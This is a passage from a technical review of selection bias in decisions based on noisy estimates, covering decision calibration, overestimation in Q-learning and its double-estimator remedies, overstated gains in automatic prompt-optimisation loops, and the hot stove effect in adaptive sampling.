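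2. For the same reason, the average predicted payoff of any other action b equals what b would really have paid in these cases.
3. The decision-maker chose a because its predicted payoff was at least as high as b's in every case. On average, a therefore really did pay at least as much as b would have.

The first step means the expected disappointment is zero, and the other two mean swap regret is zero. Swap regret is the most the decision-maker could have gained on average by following a fixed rule for replacing each action, such as giving a drug every time they chose surgery.

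Zero swap regret does not mean that every choice was the best one. In an invented example, a model predicts the benefit of surgery and of a drug. The table covers all the patients for whom it favours surgery, with equal numbers in each row:

| Prediction for surgery | Prediction for the drug | True benefit of surgery | True benefit of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
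| **Average: 8** | **4** | **8** | **4** |

The hospital expects an average benefit of 8 and gets 8. Switching all these patients to the drug would lower the average to 4, but switching only those with a prediction of 10 would raise it to 9. The predictions are decision-calibrated but not fully calibrated. If they were fully calibrated, no rule based on them could do better than acting as if they were correct.

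### Errors in the options not chosen

The proof relies on the predictions for actions that the decision-maker did not take. An example from Colini Baldeschi and colleagues shows how harmful errors in these predictions can be. Option A is always worth 1 and option B is always worth 10. The model's estimate of A is correct. Its estimate of B is 100 in a random tenth of cases and 0 in the rest, which is unbiased. The optimiser therefore picks A in 90% of cases. The predicted value of its choices averages 10.9 and the actual value averages 1.9, although always picking B would yield 10. The example can be made arbitrarily extreme. If B is worth 100 and the model's estimate of it is 10,000 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, the optimiser picks the worse option 99% of the time.

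Suppose an analyst corrects only the estimates of the options that the optimiser picked. In the version where B is worth 10, the estimate of 100 becomes 10, and the estimates and true values of the chosen options both average 1.9. The estimates now have what Colini Baldeschi and colleagues call self-consistency, meaning that they are unbiased for the options chosen by optimising those same corrected estimates. But the optimiser still picks A in 90% of cases, because the analyst has not corrected the estimates of zero.

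The paper therefore also requires the corrected estimates to be right on average for the options that other decision rules would pick using the original predictions. The analyst lists these rules, which might include "always pick B". In the example, the estimates of B average 1, although B is worth 10. Raising them all by 9 turns the zeros into 9 and the tens into 19. The optimiser then always picks B, expects 10 on average and gets 10.

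With both requirements, the optimiser does at least as well as every rule on the list, apart from a small tolerance:

1. The real average value of a listed rule's choices equals their average corrected estimate.
2. The optimiser's choices have corrected estimates at least as high, because it picks the highest.
3. By self-consistency, the average corrected estimate of the optimiser's choices equals their real average value.

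Developers who notice that a system chooses badly in certain situations often add an exception by hand. If they put the exception on the list of rules instead, the corrected system will do at least as well as the exception would have, and they will have no extra rule to maintain.

Definitions of decision calibration differ in which actions need correct average predictions. Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, explain that a guarantee against swap regret requires them for every action in each group, whereas weaker definitions require them only for the action taken.

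### Finding a violated group, adjusting and repeating

Zhao et al. and Colini Baldeschi et al. both correct a model in a loop. The program looks for a group in which the predictions are wrong on average, shifts those predictions, and checks again. This may take several rounds because a shift can change the choices and therefore the groups.

Suppose a firm can either fund a project or keep its money in an investment worth 5. Its projects are factories, shops and warehouses in equal numbers. Its analyst knows how all past projects would have turned out. In each round, the analyst shifts the predictions for the projects the firm would fund by their average error, and shifts the predictions for those it would decline by theirs.

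| | Factories | Shops | Warehouses | Funded | Expected average | Real average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 7 | 1 | 3 | | | | |
| Original predictions | 10 | 6 | 3 | Factories, shops | 7.00 | 4.33 | 11.33 |
| After round 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | Factories | 5.33 | 5.67 | 0.67 |
| After round 2 | 7 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Factories | 5.67 | 5.67 | 0.17 |

At first the firm funds factories and shops, which are worth on average 4 less than predicted. After the analyst lowers both predictions by 4, the firm stops funding shops. The funded projects are now undervalued by 1 and the declined ones overvalued by 0.5, and the analyst corrects both errors in the second round. The predictions for shops and warehouses are still wrong, but their errors cancel out among the declined projects.

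The loop has to stop because every correction reduces the squared error. In any group,

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Shifting all the predictions in a group by their average error removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The overall mean squared error therefore falls by the group's share of cases times the square of its average error. In the first round, the reduction was 2/3 × 4² = 10.67. The mean squared error started at 11.33 and cannot fall below zero, so if the analyst makes only corrections that reduce it by at least 0.5, the analyst can make at most 22.

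This also explains why the labels kept changing in the earlier example of competing answers. In that example, the analyst measured a range's success rate only on the chosen answers but applied it to every answer in the range, which could increase the overall squared error. Here, the analyst applies the shift to exactly the cases on which they measured the error.

Colini Baldeschi and colleagues move the predictions by a small fixed step instead of the full error. When the optimiser picks one of several options with values between 0 and 1, the loop needs at most

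4 × initial squared error / tolerance²

rounds, where the squared error is the sum over all options. A model that is accurate to begin with therefore needs few rounds.

The simplest version of the loop uses new data in every round. Searching many groups for a large error in the same noisy sample tends to find groups whose errors are exaggerated by chance, which is the optimiser's curse again. A randomised check makes it safer to reuse data. The number of records needed to pick one of m options then grows roughly as √m / tolerance³, so halving the tolerance takes about eight times as many records. Harder problems need far more. To pair up n people to maximise the total value of the pairs, the number of records needed grows as n⁵ / tolerance⁴ with new data in every round, or n³·⁵ / tolerance³ with reused data. An analyst could instead measure how well each listed rule performs and adopt the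 best one. That takes only about n² / tolerance² records, but it doesn't improve the predictions.

The paper's experiments all used artificial data, in which the true values depended on ten features and their squares. The original model was misspecified because it ignored the squares. There were up to 1,024 listed rules, each of which multiplied every option's prediction by a fixed weight before picking the highest. When the loop converged, picking the option with the highest corrected prediction did about as well as the best listed rule, or better. With 256 options and a tolerance of 1/16, the loop took 1,024 rounds, compared with a theoretical limit of about 260,000. With strict tolerances and little data, it often failed to converge.

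Zhao and colleagues aimed more broadly to make one model reliable for every decision-maker with at most K actions, whatever their payoffs. Their algorithm needs on the order of K / tolerance² rounds, and in each round it searches for the division of the predictions into K groups with the largest average errors. Ordinary recalibration gives a much narrower guarantee. If a model is rightly 70% confident that a skin lesion is harmless, a doctor still doesn't know how much of the other 30% is cancer. Zhao and colleagues show that calibrated confidence in the most likely answer is enough only for someone who either gives an answer or declines to, and who considers all wrong answers equally bad.

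They tested the method on images of skin lesions, using a neural network that assigned probabilities to seven conditions. A hypothetical hospital used these probabilities to decide whom to treat. Its losses were generally much higher than the network's predictions implied, but after the correction, predicted and actual losses almost matched. The researchers also generated 500 random sets of payoffs for three possible actions. They first corrected the predictions with temperature scaling, and about five rounds of the algorithm were then enough to shrink the gap between predicted and actual losses. The decisions improved only slightly. On a set of everyday images with 1,000 categories, the benefit was smaller, and the algorithm needed more rounds and was more prone to overfitting.

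### Predictions made one after another

These corrections assume that future cases will resemble past ones. Noarov and colleagues drop this assumption. In each round of their setting, a forecaster makes a prediction, a decision-maker acts on it, and then the outcome becomes known. The outcomes need not follow a stable pattern, and an adversary who knows all the earlier rounds may choose them.

The forecaster must randomise, because an adversary who could work out the next prediction could always make it wrong. The algorithm tracks the bias in each group so far, then draws its next prediction from a distribution chosen so that no outcome is expected to make the largest biases worse. This is possible because a forecaster who knew the adversary's probabilities could predict the average outcome and have no bias on average. By the minimax theorem, a randomising forecaster can guarantee the same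 result without knowing those probabilities.

With K actions and T rounds, average swap regret shrinks roughly as √(K/T), so four times as many rounds halve it. Full calibration takes much longer. Roth and Shi (2024) report in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* that the average error of the best methods then known shrank as T^(−1/(2d+1)) for predictions consisting of d numbers. With ten numbers, halving the error would take about two million times as many rounds. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) groups forecast errors by the response they lead to, because grouping them by the whole forecast would take exponentially many groups.

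The groups depend on the decision-maker's payoffs, and even a small difference in payoffs can undo the guarantee. In an example based on one by Roth and Shi, the forecast chance of rain alternates between 45% and 55%. It always rains after a forecast of 45% and never after one of 55%. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is at least 45% takes it every day. For this person the forecasts are decision-calibrated, because they average 50% and it rains on half the days. Someone with slightly different payoffs, who takes an umbrella only when the chance is at least 50%, carries it on every dry day and gets wet on every rainy one.

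Roth and Shi therefore look for forecasts that work for everyone. When the forecast is a single number and payoffs are linear, each person takes a given action over one unbroken interval of forecasts, so the forecasts only need to be unbiased on every interval. If the forecaster rounds to a grid of 100 values, there are about 5,000 intervals, and average swap regret again shrinks at close to the rate of 1/√T. Forecasts of two numbers involve polygons instead of intervals, and regret shrinks more slowly. For longer forecasts, Roth and Shi assume that people's choices change gradually with the forecast instead of switching at a threshold. Their method then avoids the slow rates of full calibration, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the forecast.

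### Taking predictions at face value

In the surgery example, the hospital could do better than follow the predictions, but only if it knew which patients the model misjudged. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, ask what a decision-maker should do who knows only that the predictions satisfy a certain calibration condition. They consider every possible truth that fits the condition and look for the rule with the best worst case. If the predictions are decision-calibrated, that rule is to take them at face value. The reasoning is short:

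1. Acting at face value earns the promised payoff on average under every truth that fits the condition.
2. One of these possible truths is that the predictions are exactly right.
3. If they are, no other rule based on them can earn more than the promised payoff, so no other rule has a better worst case.

If the hospital takes the predictions at face value, its average benefit is 8 whether the true benefits are those in the table or exactly match the predictions. Giving the drug to the patients with a prediction of 10 yields 9 in the first case but only 5 in the second. The result also holds if the predictions satisfy further calibration conditions, so one model can serve several decision-makers if it is decision-calibrated for each of them.

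A weaker guarantee may require more caution. Suppose a firm should launch a product if its chance of success exceeds 60%, and the model gives 62%. If the analyst knows only that predictions between 50% and 70% are right on average, and that they average 58%, then under the cautious rule the firm should assume a 58% chance and not launch the product.

Kiyani and colleagues tested a cautious rule on decisions about bicycle-hire capacity and housing investment. The predictions came from neural networks whose errors were approximately uncorrelated with their predictions, a condition that ordinary training produces without further correction. On normal test data for bicycle hire, acting on the predictions at face value scored 0.474 and the cautious rule scored 0.463. When the researchers changed the outcomes to hurt the face-value rule as much as the condition allowed, it scored 0.393 and the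 cautious rule 0.412. In the housing test too, the cautious rule did slightly worse on normal data and did better only when the researchers had designed the outcomes to be harmful.

### Conditions and limits

The analyst must know or estimate what the actions not taken would have achieved. This is easiest when one fact determines the payoff of every action, as a diagnosis does in the skin-lesion example. Colini Baldeschi and colleagues likewise assume training data that contain the value of every option. A firm that never learns how its declined projects would have turned out can correct its predictions for funded projects, but has no direct way to discover that it undervalues declined ones.

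The guarantee can fail if the mix of cases changes, as can a map fitted to a selection rule. It still holds if the forecaster keeps updating, as in the method of Noarov and colleagues, but it covers the average over all rounds, so the predictions could be wrong for some time after a change.

The guarantees also require payoffs to be linear in the outcome. The electricity supplier whose cost is the squared difference between its commitment and demand does not meet this condition, because its cost depends on the square of demand. It would meet the condition if the model also predicted the average of squared demand, since the cost is linear in demand and squared demand together. Lu and colleagues extend the guarantees to many non-linear payoffs by adding predicted quantities in this way, though in general the number required grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

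Checking the predictions for one decision with a few actions takes a moderate amount of data, but checking them for all possible decisions can be impossible. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any sample, every prediction is a different number, so a rule devised afterwards can replace each one with the outcome that followed. The model then appears to have large swap regret, however big the sample. They propose that decision-makers round the predictions before acting, so that many cases share the same value. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) instead limit the alternative rules, for example to those that preserve the order of the predictions.

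Finally, the guarantee covers averages, not single decisions. Zhao and colleagues stress that a hospital can rely on it when planning for all its patients but cannot promise any one patient a good result. Other information may also allow better decisions, since, as Simeone notes, acting on calibrated predictions is the best policy only among those that use nothing else about the case. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of a model that predicts disease risk accurately for the whole population but not for patients with a certain medical history. An analyst who knows about such a group can add it to the conditions that the predictions must satisfy, but needs enough records of those patients to correct the predictions.

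## Repeated selection in systems that learn from their own estimates

Recalibration and decision calibration compare predictions with outcomes. Some systems instead update an estimate using another of their own estimates, chosen because it was the highest. The overestimate carries over to the new estimate, and errors can build up over many steps.

### How overestimates build up in Q-learning

Q-learning is a method by which a program learns from trial and error which action to take in each situation, or state. The program stores a value estimate for every action in every state, meaning the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards. When an action brings a reward r and leads to a new state, the program moves the action's estimate towards

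r + γ × (highest value estimate in the new state)

A program that learns from its own estimates can update its estimate of an action's value toward a target, which is the reward it just received plus the highest estimate in the new state multiplied by a discount factor γ. This factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Using an estimate in the target, known as bootstrapping, lets the program learn without waiting for all the later rewards. But the highest estimate in the new state is too high on average, even if every estimate in that state is unbiased, so the program learns from an inflated target.

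Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this bias. Suppose the new state offers m equally good actions, whose estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. On average, m random points divide this range, which is 2ε wide, into m + 1 equal gaps. The highest error is one gap below the top:

average highest error = ε − 2ε/(m + 1) = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

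The update multiplies this error by γ, so

bias per step = γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the bias is 0.6ε. If one action is clearly better than the rest, the bias is almost zero. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many moves lead to similar places, than in games with few good moves.

The next update passes the error back to the preceding state, where choosing the highest estimate adds a new one. Let c be the average highest error, and suppose a robot earns 1 for the move that reaches its goal and nothing before. An action k moves before the final one is truly worth γᵏ. If the full bias arises at every step, its estimate is on average

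γᵏ + c(γ + γ² + … + γᵏ)

The table uses c = 0.1, which corresponds to five actions and errors of up to 0.15.

| Moves before the final one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value, γ = 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Estimate, γ = 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| True value, γ = 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Estimate, γ = 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.36 |

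With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the estimates hardly differ, so small errors can send the robot the wrong way. With γ at 0.95, the estimates rise with distance from the goal, so a robot that follows them moves away from it. This reversal happens whenever γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), which is 0.91 here.

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the actions are equally good at every step. But Thrun and Schwartz also simulated a robot with five possible moves, and it failed completely when the discount factor was 0.98 or more, even with the best of their six learning methods. With one of the poorer methods, estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although no reward exceeded 1.

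In *Double Q-learning*, a 2010 paper, van Hasselt tested Q-learning on roulette. The program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away with nothing. After 100,000 trials of every action, it valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67, so it wrongly preferred all of them to walking away. Every bet led back to the same table, so each estimate included the same inflated value for continuing to play. With a discount factor of 0.95, the error would eventually fade, but the estimates fell very slowly because the nth trial had a weight of only 1/n. Giving later trials more weight reduced the estimates to about $9.60.

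Systematic errors can also cause overestimation, for example when a model has the wrong form. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) consider m equally good actions whose estimation errors average zero across the actions but are not all zero. They prove that the highest estimate is then too high by at least the root mean square error divided by √(m − 1). For five actions, that is half the root mean square error. The bound holds even if the errors are correlated or entirely systematic.

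### One estimate to choose and another to value

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, applies sample splitting to every update. The program keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and uses each experience to update only one of them. To update A, it finds the action with the highest estimate in A but uses B's estimate of that action's value. To update B, it swaps the roles. In the roulette test, the estimates approached the true values much faster.

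This double estimator is right on average for the action it picks, but Q-learning needs the value of the best action. Its average estimate falls short of that value by the average regret, which was 0.31 in the earlier sample-splitting example with options worth 1 and 0. The shortfall is zero only if A always picks a best action, as it does when all the actions are equally good.

Underestimates can build up too. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.99. The second state pays 1 per step for ever, so it is worth 100. In the first state, the program can stay and earn 1.1 per step, worth 110 in total, or collect 1 and move to the second state, worth 100 in total. Errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

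Suppose the program currently values the first state at 100.16:

1. Staying appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, only 0.26 more than leaving.
2. Because of the errors, the program picks staying only 62% of the time.
3. The second estimate values its choices correctly on average, giving 0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100 = 100.16.

The update returns the value it started with, so the value can remain near 100 for a long time, although random errors may eventually move it away. Ordinary Q-learning does not get stuck in this example, because taking the highest noisy estimate raises the value until staying is clearly better.

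Other methods try to balance the two biases. Averaging several sets of estimates reduces the noise and therefore the overestimation. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) instead takes the lowest of several estimates for each action, then picks the action for which this value is highest. The number of estimates controls the bias. Its experiments also showed that underestimation is not always better than overestimation.

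### Overestimation in recent work

By 2015 researchers had combined Q-learning with neural networks, most famously in DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from screen images. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 games they tested. In two of the games, its score fell as the estimates rose. They proposed Double DQN, which chooses an action with the current network and estimates its value with an older copy. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%.

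Double DQN uses an older copy of its network to evaluate the actions that the current network selects. The copy shares many of the current network's errors, so it is a poor substitute for an independent estimate. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 games. They trained two sets of estimates that learned from each other and shared the network's early layers. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47.

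Separating the estimates further lowered performance. With two entirely separate networks, the program often underestimated values and scored 23% above Double DQN overall, compared with 31% for the shared network. When each separate network also learned from its own store of experiences, overestimation fell again but the program played much worse, possibly because each network had to generalise from less varied data.

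Recent theory explains why the bias is hard to avoid. *ADDQ* (2025) considers a simple problem with k actions whose rewards are noisy, with standard deviation σ. However the program explores, provided it explores enough, the overestimate after n attempts is at least of the order of

σ × √(k × log k / n)

Adding actions increases the bias because it leaves less data for each action and gives the program more estimates to choose from. Quadrupling the number of attempts halves the lower limit on the bias.

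Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate upper limits for positive and negative errors. The limit for positive errors falls more slowly because taking the highest estimate can amplify them. This evidence is indirect, since the errors in any particular run need not differ in the way their upper limits do.

An update can use the average estimate over the actions the program would actually take, instead of the highest estimate. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) compared the two methods with artificial noise in the estimates. Using the highest estimate made learning faster, but the estimates settled above the best achievable values. The paper therefore proposes starting with the highest estimate and gradually moving to the average.

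### Pessimism with fixed datasets

A program that can act will often discover its overestimates, because it tries the actions that look best. A program that learns from a fixed set of records, such as old hospital data, can't test its estimates this way. Its highest estimates may be overestimates of actions that are rare in the records, and bootstrapping spreads these errors to other states.

Pessimistic methods lower the estimates of actions with little data. Thrun and Schwartz suggested this in 1993. A program could predict low values wherever records are sparse, or train on artificial examples with low values. This is the same idea as choosing by a lower confidence bound. Pessimism makes overestimates rarer but underestimates more common, so the program may pass over a good action that few people have tried.

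### Keeping a change if it scores better

Systems that edit their own instructions, like the language models Hu and Tang tested, also build on earlier selections. The highest-scoring new version replaces the current instruction if its score is higher, and versions in the next round must then beat that score.

Hu and Tang's model of a single round adds two errors to each version's true gain, one shared by all versions and one specific to that version. It assumes the questions are new, so the shared error averages zero. But most real systems reuse their questions, so the current instruction may have been chosen because of luck on the same questions.

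To measure the effect, Hu and Tang ran loops of 20 rounds, with four new versions in each round. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types and solving school maths problems. Each loop used the same selection questions in every round, and they measured true accuracy on 600 held-out questions. They wrote down the design before the first run and repeated each condition eight times. The table gives averages in percentage points.

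| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 questions | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| Question types, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Bank messages, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| Maths problems, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

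The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On the bank messages, scores in the loops with 16 questions rose by an average of 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly. Using 256 questions took 16 times as many evaluations and clearly improved the real results only for question types.

Most rewrites after the first were harmful, so the loops had few real improvements to find. The average effect of later rewrites ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points across the settings, and using a larger model to write them made little difference.

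The overestimate accumulates because each accepted version brings its own luck with it. If an instruction's inflation is its score minus its true accuracy, then

overstatement of an accepted gain = inflation of the new version − inflation of the old one

With 16 questions, the current instruction's inflation relative to the starting instruction's averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 questions, it ended at 1.7 points.

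### Lock-in of a lucky instruction

In Q-learning, an inflated estimate raises the next one. In loops where a new version must beat the current version's score, an inflated score can instead make the current version harder to replace. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of 16 questions right by luck. A new version with a true accuracy of 70% must get at least 13 right to replace it. If its successes on these questions are independent of the old version's, the chance of this is 25%. Had the current instruction scored 10, close to its true accuracy, the chance would have been 66%. If the old version scored well because the questions were easy for both versions, the new one is also likely to score higher, so the lucky score makes replacement less difficult than the independent case suggests.

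Some of the results fit this account. With 16 questions, gains accepted after an earlier replacement were overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in the model for new questions. A high score to beat could explain the difference, because a new version must be better or luckier to pass it, but the experiments did not isolate the mechanism. In the second half of the main exploratory runs, only 1.7% of new versions scored above the current instruction, though 16% did better than it on the held-out questions. Nearly all of those held-out gains were below 1.8 points, about one standard error, so many may not have been real.

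Lock-in can also be useful when most changes are harmful. In a small test with three runs per method, Hu and Tang drew new selection questions in every round, which prevents the current instruction from keeping its lucky score. These loops accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 in the loops that reused their questions, and a larger share of those changes were harmful. Their final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3. The loops with new questions had fewer valid versions to choose from, so this comparison is only suggestive.

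### Stricter acceptance rules

If most changes are harmful, an obvious remedy is to require a larger measured gain. With independent errors, the Bayesian adjustment gives the threshold

−(average true gain) × error variance / variance of true gains

Suppose new versions lower accuracy by 5 points on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points. The threshold for adopting a new version is 5 × 100/25 = 20 points. If the measured gain is smaller, the new version is probably less accurate than the current one.

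Hu and Tang tested a Bayesian rule of this kind, with a prior from pilot runs. For single decisions on 16 new questions, it did 0.77 points better than accepting any apparent improvement, mainly because it accepted changes 8% of the time instead of 44%.

Over whole runs with 16 reused questions, the advantage disappeared. The Bayesian rule ended an average of 2.1 points below simple acceptance, and a rule that chose a version on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Both differences may be due to chance. A conventional significance test did worse on question types, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

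One possible explanation is lock-in. If new rewrites must already beat a lucky score, an additional threshold mostly blocks real improvements. A strict rule can also reject the first rewrite, which brought much of the total gain on question types. The results do not rule out a better rule, but they show that a rule's success in isolated decisions is weak evidence of how it will perform in a loop that reuses its questions.

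### Two existing prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang used more recent models to test GEPA and MIPROv2, two programs that developers already use to improve instructions automatically. GEPA prompts a language model to reflect on failures and write new instructions, then returns the one that scores highest on a validation set. MIPROv2 generates a fixed set of instructions and searches among them.

With 16 validation questions and a budget of 2,250 evaluations, GEPA's scores on question types implied a gain of 45.0 points, but the real gain was 18.5. With 256 questions, the scores understated the gain by 1.9 points, but the real gain was almost the same, at 19.0. With the smaller set, GEPA built up 91 candidates instead of 9, and the wider search apparently compensated for the noisier choice among them.

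MIPROv2 chose from the same candidates with either set, so it could not benefit in this way. On question types, the larger set raised the real gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points. On bank messages with 16 questions, the returned instructions were 1.6 points worse than the starting instruction, although their scores implied a gain of 5.0 points, an overstatement of 6.6.

These figures describe the scores the optimisers use for selection. GEPA's developers measured their published gains on separate test sets, so the same error does not affect those gains.

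### An audit with 64 untouched questions

A developer can check a loop's progress by scoring the starting instruction and the latest one on questions that the loop has never used for selection. Hu and Tang compared several ways of reporting the gain in 151 runs with 16 selection questions:

| Estimate of the gain | Average overstatement, points | Typical error (root mean square), points |
|---|---|---|
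| The loop's own scores | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's scores after shrinkage | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 untouched questions | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 untouched questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 untouched questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed most of the average bias without extra evaluations. But under simple acceptance, biases in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points, because shrinkage cannot correct an error that affects all the versions in a round equally.

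Like sample splitting, the audit is unbiased, but each estimate depends on which 64 questions the developer draws. If only one of the two instructions leads to a correct answer on a fifth of all questions, the standard error of the measured gain is about √(0.2/64), or 5.6 points. The real gain in these runs averaged 6.2 points, so a developer often cannot tell a typical improvement from none with a single audit. Measuring a gain of a few points takes several hundred questions.

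Auditing two instructions on 64 questions takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop uses. The developer should run the audit once, at the end, because choosing between instructions by their audit results would bring the overstatement back.

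## Learning only from the outcomes of chosen options

An audit corrects the estimate for the instruction a loop kept but gives no new information about the versions the loop discarded. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) opens with the same problem in choosing restaurants. Most people go back to places they liked, so if the first good meal was a fluke, they soon notice and correct their overestimate. But they avoid places they disliked, so they never find out if the bad meal was a fluke, and their underestimate persists.

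In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

### Giving up after one bad result

Suppose a known option yields 0, and an unknown one yields 1.2 or −0.8 with equal chance, for an average of 0.2. A learner tries the unknown option once. If the result is −0.8, the learner returns to the known option for good, and the estimate stays at −0.8. If the result is 1.2, the learner keeps trying the unknown option, and the estimate eventually settles at 0.2. The final estimate therefore averages (−0.8 + 0.2)/2 = −0.3, which is below the option's true average of 0.2.

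The average depends on how thoroughly learners check a good first result:

| Further trials after a good first result | 0 | 1 | 4 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate after a good first result | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Estimate after a bad first result | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| **Average over all learners** | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

With no further trials, the positive and negative errors cancel. Each further trial reduces the positive error and leaves the negative error unchanged.

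None of these learners ends up disappointed, but those who give up have a regret of 0.2 on every later decision.

Someone who compares estimates once chooses noisy options too often, but learners who can abandon an option after a bad start reject noisy options too often. If the unknown option paid 0.3 or 0.1 instead, it would still be worth 0.2 on average, but nobody would give it up. Denrell and March conclude that learning from experience is biased against risky and new options, even if the learner doesn't dislike risk. Slower learning or a poorer memory reduces this bias, but also makes people persist longer with options that really are bad.

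In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) proves that the bias remains even if a bad start leads the learner to try an option fewer times rather than abandon it. Suppose an option is worth 0, and each trial has normal noise with standard deviation 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. An average of +1 after two trials shrinks to an expected 1/6 after twelve, while an average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after three. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 59% of learners end with a negative average.

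Bayesian learners with the right prior make no error on average, but most of them still come to believe that their option is worse than average. Denrell simulated such learners using the same trial rule, true values with mean 0 and variance 1, and errors with variance 5. Half of the options were worth less than 0, but 58% of the learners believed that theirs was. The negative beliefs were based on fewer trials, so they stayed closer to 0. The positive beliefs were fewer but stronger, so the average belief was still 0.

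*Inaccurate Stereotypes from Adaptive Exploration* (2021) reports two online experiments with 2,404 people, which show that this kind of sampling is enough to create false impressions of social groups. AI agents can also overgeneralise from one failure. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents learn unfamiliar games, describes an agent running on Claude Opus 5 whose instructions changed between games. The agent had tried to fuse one pair of gems, jade and opal, and got only slag. Its later instructions ruled out all fusions at the two higher levels, including combinations it had never tried. This single case does not show how often agents make the mistake.

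### When averages are too low and when they are too high

Researchers often collect data in this way on purpose. A clinical trial may assign more patients to treatments that start well, and a website may show a promising design to more visitors. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that after a fixed number of observations, the average result for each option is too low or exactly right in expectation, provided that the rule for picking the next option meets two conditions:

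- If the rule picks an option when its average is low, it would also pick it when its average is higher and everything else is the same.
- If the rule does not pick an option, that option's results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

This can hold in the same data as the optimiser's curse, although the two seem to contradict each other. In an example based on one of theirs, two treatments each succeed half the time. A doctor tries each treatment on one patient, then gives a third patient the one with the better result, or treatment 1 if the results are tied. The four possible pairs of first results are equally likely, and the table shows the average final success rates for each pair.

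| First results (treatments 1 and 2) | Third patient gets | Estimate for 1 | Estimate for 2 | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Success, failure | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Failure, success | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Failure, failure | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | | **0.44** | **0.44** | **0.69** |

On average, each treatment's estimate is too low, but the higher of the two estimates is too high. Both can be true because the treatment with the higher estimate varies from trial to trial.

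Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate three ways in which results can influence an estimate. In each case, they ask what happens if one of an option's results is higher and all other potential results stay the same:

- **Sampling.** If the option then gets at least as many trials, its average is biased downwards.
- **Stopping.** If the experiment then ends no later, the bias is upwards. Someone who tests a treatment with a 50% success rate until its first success will report an average success rate of 69%.
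- **Choosing.** If the analyst is then at least as likely to report on that option, the bias is again upwards.

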